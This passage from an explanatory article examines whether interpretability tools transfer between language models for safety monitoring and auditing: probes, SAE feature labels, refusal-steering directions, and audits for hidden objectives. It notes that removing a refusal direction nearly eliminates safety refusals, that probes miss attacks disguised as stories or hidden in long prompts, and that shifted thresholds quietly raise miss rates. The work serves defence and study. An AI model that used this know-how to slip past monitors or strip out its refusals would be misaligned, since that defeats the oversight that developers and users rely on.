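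The method held up better than the explanation that models have one mechanism for refusing, which this direction controls. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and questions with missing information. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more detail.

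Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals more broadly. So the method works well in these models even though the simplest explanation of its success is incomplete.

### What each use requires

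| Use in the new model | What has to match | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probe refitted on the same texts | No coordinates, but the new model has to represent the property | The probe learns something that usually accompanies the property |
| Probe weights copied unchanged | The coordinates that the probe reads, including their scale | The new model's activations are rotated |
| Probe moved with a map | Linear content, for this property | The map predicts cows from grass |
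| Reused feature labels | Individual latents | The new SAE divides up the concept differently |
| Moved steering vector | Linear content, and the direction's effect on later layers | The vector also changes something else |
| Circuit explanation | Circuits, including the effects of interventions | The ReLU neurons in the two AND networks do different jobs |
| Claim that a mechanism is absent | Every way in which the new model could do the same thing | The new model uses features that the old one lacks |

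A claim that the new model lacks something requires the most sameness, because it concerns everything in that model. The other uses only require the new model to have a counterpart of something in the old one. Even if every feature of model A has an exact counterpart in model B, B can have further features that a search with A's tools would not find. B can also have several circuits for one task, so ruling out the circuit known from A does not rule out the others. Someone who removed the safety direction and concluded that the model could no longer refuse would have been wrong for a similar reason.

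Such claims are even harder to support when the mechanism is rarely active. If it is active on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time.

### The argument for reusing a fitted tool

To rely on a fitted tool in a new model without refitting it, one would have to argue as follows:

1. The two models agree at some level.
2. The tool needs agreement only at that level.
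3. The agreement extends to the rare features that matter for safety.
4. It also holds on the inputs where a model misbehaves.
5. The feature does the same causal work in both models.

Some agreement between networks is easy to find. A rotation relates the representations of Pythia models trained from different seeds, and even vision and language models agree roughly on which inputs are similar. Whether such agreement helps with monitoring or auditing depends on the tool being used.

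A linear probe on one layer requires only that the models share linear content, but probes built for deployment often require more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 that reads every layer at once. It missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks in the test set, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Moving it to another model would require an accurate map for all the layers together.

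In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that score every token of a prompt and keep only the highest scores. A few badly converted tokens among several hundred thousand can set off an alarm in such a probe, so a map's average error matters little. Even without transfer, one version flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of harmless long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens.

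The maps themselves can miss rare features. Suppose a layer varies equally along 1,000 directions, each with a variance of one, and a safety-relevant feature is active on one text in 10,000 with a strength of ten. The feature contributes a variance of 0.01, so a map could omit it and still explain 99.999% of the total variance. About one of the 12,800 passages that Sadeghi and Becker used to fit their maps would contain the feature.

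Feature labels have a similar weakness. The latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be unstable tended to be rare and tied to spelling. A latent for a backdoor's password would be both, so it might well be missing from a second SAE of the same model, and would be even more likely to be missing from an SAE of another model.

Agreement on ordinary inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on inputs where a model misbehaves. Usama and Chang found high similarity on problems most models failed, but wrong answers on a science test are honest mistakes, so this is little evidence about inputs on which a model deceives or follows a hidden instruction.

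Kramár and colleagues report more relevant results, although they tested each probe only on the model it was fitted to. Their standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over tokens, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe they selected for further tests missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 9% of plain ones. If changing the form of the prompt can raise the miss rate this much within one model, a transferred probe needs testing on each form separately.

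Whether the feature has to play the same causal role in a new model depends on what the tool detects. A monitor for dangerous requests classifies the user's text. It can work even if the model never uses the feature the probe reads, as long as the feature is present whenever the request is dangerous. With a monitor for deception, whether a text is deceptive depends on what this particular model is doing. If the new model can deceive without the feature, the probe will miss that deception.

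Usama and Chang's correctness probe transferred slightly between models, although removing its directions changed few answers. The answers weren't simply hard to change, since removing the most influential single attention head changed 20% to 63% of them in six models. (Such heads may matter for nearly everything the model does, so this doesn't show where correctness is represented.)

A steering test alone can't show that two features are causally the same, since 11 different directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. If a vector moved to a new model makes that model refuse, it may be the counterpart of the original or just another direction that causes refusals.

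The premises about rare features and misbehaviour are the weakest. Most evidence for universality comes from common features on ordinary text, and researchers can't easily collect examples of a failure they haven't yet seen.

### False alarms after a transfer

A small change in a monitor's error rate can matter a lot when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so about 8% of its alarms are real. If transferring the probe raises the rate to 0.5%, it flags about 5,000 harmless requests, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. These rates are realistic, since Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary short requests.

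This can happen even if the probe still ranks requests well. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and those of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted up by 4.37. A threshold of 3.09 then gives the original numbers. The table shows the results when the transfer moves all scores by about half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same.

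| Scores after the transfer | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Alarms that are real | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 0.999 |
| 0.51 higher | 5,000 | 96 | 2% | 0.999 |
| 0.51 lower | 160 | 78 | 33% | 0.999 |

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same in all three cases. Most transfer studies, including Sadeghi and Becker's, report AUROC or a similar measure, and a good result on these measures doesn't mean that the old threshold will work.

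The case in the last row is more dangerous. Reviewers would notice a flood of false alarms within hours, but if the scores fall, they see fewer alarms, and a larger share of those are real. The probe seems to have improved, even though it misses more than twice as many harmful requests.

If only the threshold is wrong, a team can fix it without labels by setting it to flag the same share of traffic on the new model as on the old one, provided the mix of requests hasn't changed. If the ranking is also worse, no threshold will restore the original performance.

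### What laboratories do

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops Claude, both describe probes fitted to the model they will guard. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations.

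Refitting a probe is cheap compared with retraining an SAE:

| Tool | What refitting takes |
|---|---|
| Refusal direction (Joad and colleagues) | 64 prompts, plus a search for the layer, token position and strength |
| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 3,175 labelled examples, plus validation data; 22 times the training cost if it includes long prompts |
| Claude probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | About a quarter of the labelled conversations available; more did not help |
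| SAE | Often billions of tokens, then new labels for thousands of latents |

Joad and colleagues encountered this difference with Qwen-7B-Chat. They computed refusal directions for the model but left it out of their SAE analysis because they found no public SAE for that exact version.

Training probes on long prompts is difficult because the prompts' activations don't fit into the memory of the chips used for training. Kramár and colleagues largely avoided this problem by changing the probe's design. A probe whose design was found by automated search reached a weighted error of 2.53% when trained only on short prompts, compared with 2.38% for an attention probe trained on long ones. Good designs are therefore worth reusing, but the best one depends on the task. On public datasets where the training and test texts were alike, they found that ordinary attention probes were among the best.

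Data and labels also carry over between models. Cunningham and colleagues trained the Sonnet 4 probe on the conversations they had used for earlier classifiers, with labels from a classifier that reads the text. A text classifier doesn't require the models it guards to be similar internally, so a laboratory can keep using it when the model changes. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that even a small text classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, compared with about 377,000 for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters.

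Their production system combines the two. The probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a text classifier, and a weighted sum of both scores determines whether the answer is blocked. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests for refusal. Here, a rise in the probe's false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% would mostly add some computation. But attacks that the probe misses never reach the text classifier. The probe also has a weight of 0.55 in the final score, so an error in its scale would also affect the decision.

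Audits before a release rely more on explanations of individual features. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another) and activation oracles among the tools used to investigate the model's behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview taken during or after its later training. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the auditors used gradients to find the ones that had a causal effect. This is also method transfer. If training continued after the snapshot, applying the SAE to the finished model was a small artefact transfer as well, like moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version.

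*Section 3*, from the same summary, describes probes that monitor Mythos Preview for three categories of cyber misuse. More recently, Anthropic reported on its Transparency Hub that it had deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with "the same chemical and biological misuse protections" as Claude Opus 5. That phrase describes the type of protection, so any probes involved could have been either refitted or reused.

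Researchers can also test auditing methods on models with a known flaw. Marks and colleagues (2025), for example, studied audits of a model with a hidden objective. According to Wu and Che, such studies test whether auditors can find the root cause of a model's behaviour with behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools. Success would show that the method can find that objective in that model, but it would not show that feature labels from one model can be trusted in another unless the auditors had used labels from a different model.

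### Refitting or transferring

There is a strong case for refitting most monitors to the new model. Refitting doesn't require the two models to represent features the same way, and a team with enough labelled examples to check a transferred probe properly usually has enough to train a new one. But a new probe can learn a new shortcut. If "mentions a chemical" is easier to read from the new model than "asks for a weapon", a probe trained on data where the two occur together may detect mentions of chemicals instead of requests for weapons.

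The case for transferring a probe is strongest when the labels can't be shared or don't exist for the new model. A laboratory might be willing to share a probe for biological weapons but not the prompts used to train it, and the recipient could fit the map between the models on harmless text. Deception is harder because the labels depend on the model. A request for a weapon is dangerous whichever model receives it, but a statement that one model made deceptively may be an honest mistake by another. Auditors would have to establish again when the new model is lying, which is what they want the probe for.

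Scarce labels also make it hard to know whether the transfer worked. If a transferred probe catches 18 of 20 known attacks, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

A transferred probe can still help find examples for training a new one. In the earlier example, reviewers who read requests at random would find one harmful request in 10,000. If they read only the requests flagged by the probe with 5,000 false alarms, they would find one in about 57. But they would never see the attacks that the old probe missed, and the new probe may then miss similar attacks, so some of the training examples should come from other sources.

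### Checks on the new model

The first step with a transferred monitor is to recalibrate its threshold on the new model's own traffic. This takes little data. Kramár and colleagues used 8,283 harmless short prompts for validation, a set in which a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 8 false alarms and a rate of 0.5% about 41. Measuring the catch rate requires harmful examples that were not used to fit the probe or the map, with separate results for long prompts, conversations over several turns and disguised attacks. The transferred probe should also be compared with one refitted on whatever labels exist. If the refitted probe does as well, there is no reason to accept the additional assumptions behind the transfer.

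Before relying on feature labels taken from another model, an auditor should use each label to predict which new texts will activate the latent in the new model, including texts that nearly fit the label. For example, a latent labelled "deception" should not activate on an honest discussion of fraud. To claim that the feature *causes* a behaviour, the auditor also has to change its activation and compare the effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions.

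A transferred steering vector needs to be tested for side effects as well as its intended effect. Joad and colleagues measured how often a model refused both harmful and harmless requests, and found that both rates approached 100% at high steering strengths. Testing only harmful requests would have made those strengths look excellent.

The best way to check a circuit explanation is to predict the effect of an intervention and then carry out the intervention. The same check distinguished the two AND networks. It is most informative when a plausible alternative circuit would give a different result.

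No single check justifies claiming that a mechanism is absent, but an auditor can measure how well her search works by testing it on planted examples. A colleague could train some copies of the new model to pursue different hidden objectives, and she could then search a set of copies without knowing which ones have an objective. If she finds nine out of ten, a negative result on the real model is some evidence that it has none. The evidence is weaker for objectives that arose during ordinary training, which may be harder to find than ones added in a short fine-tune. She should also search the part of the model's activity that the borrowed features don't explain. Even then, she can report only that, on the inputs she tried, she found no mechanism of the kinds her colleague planted.
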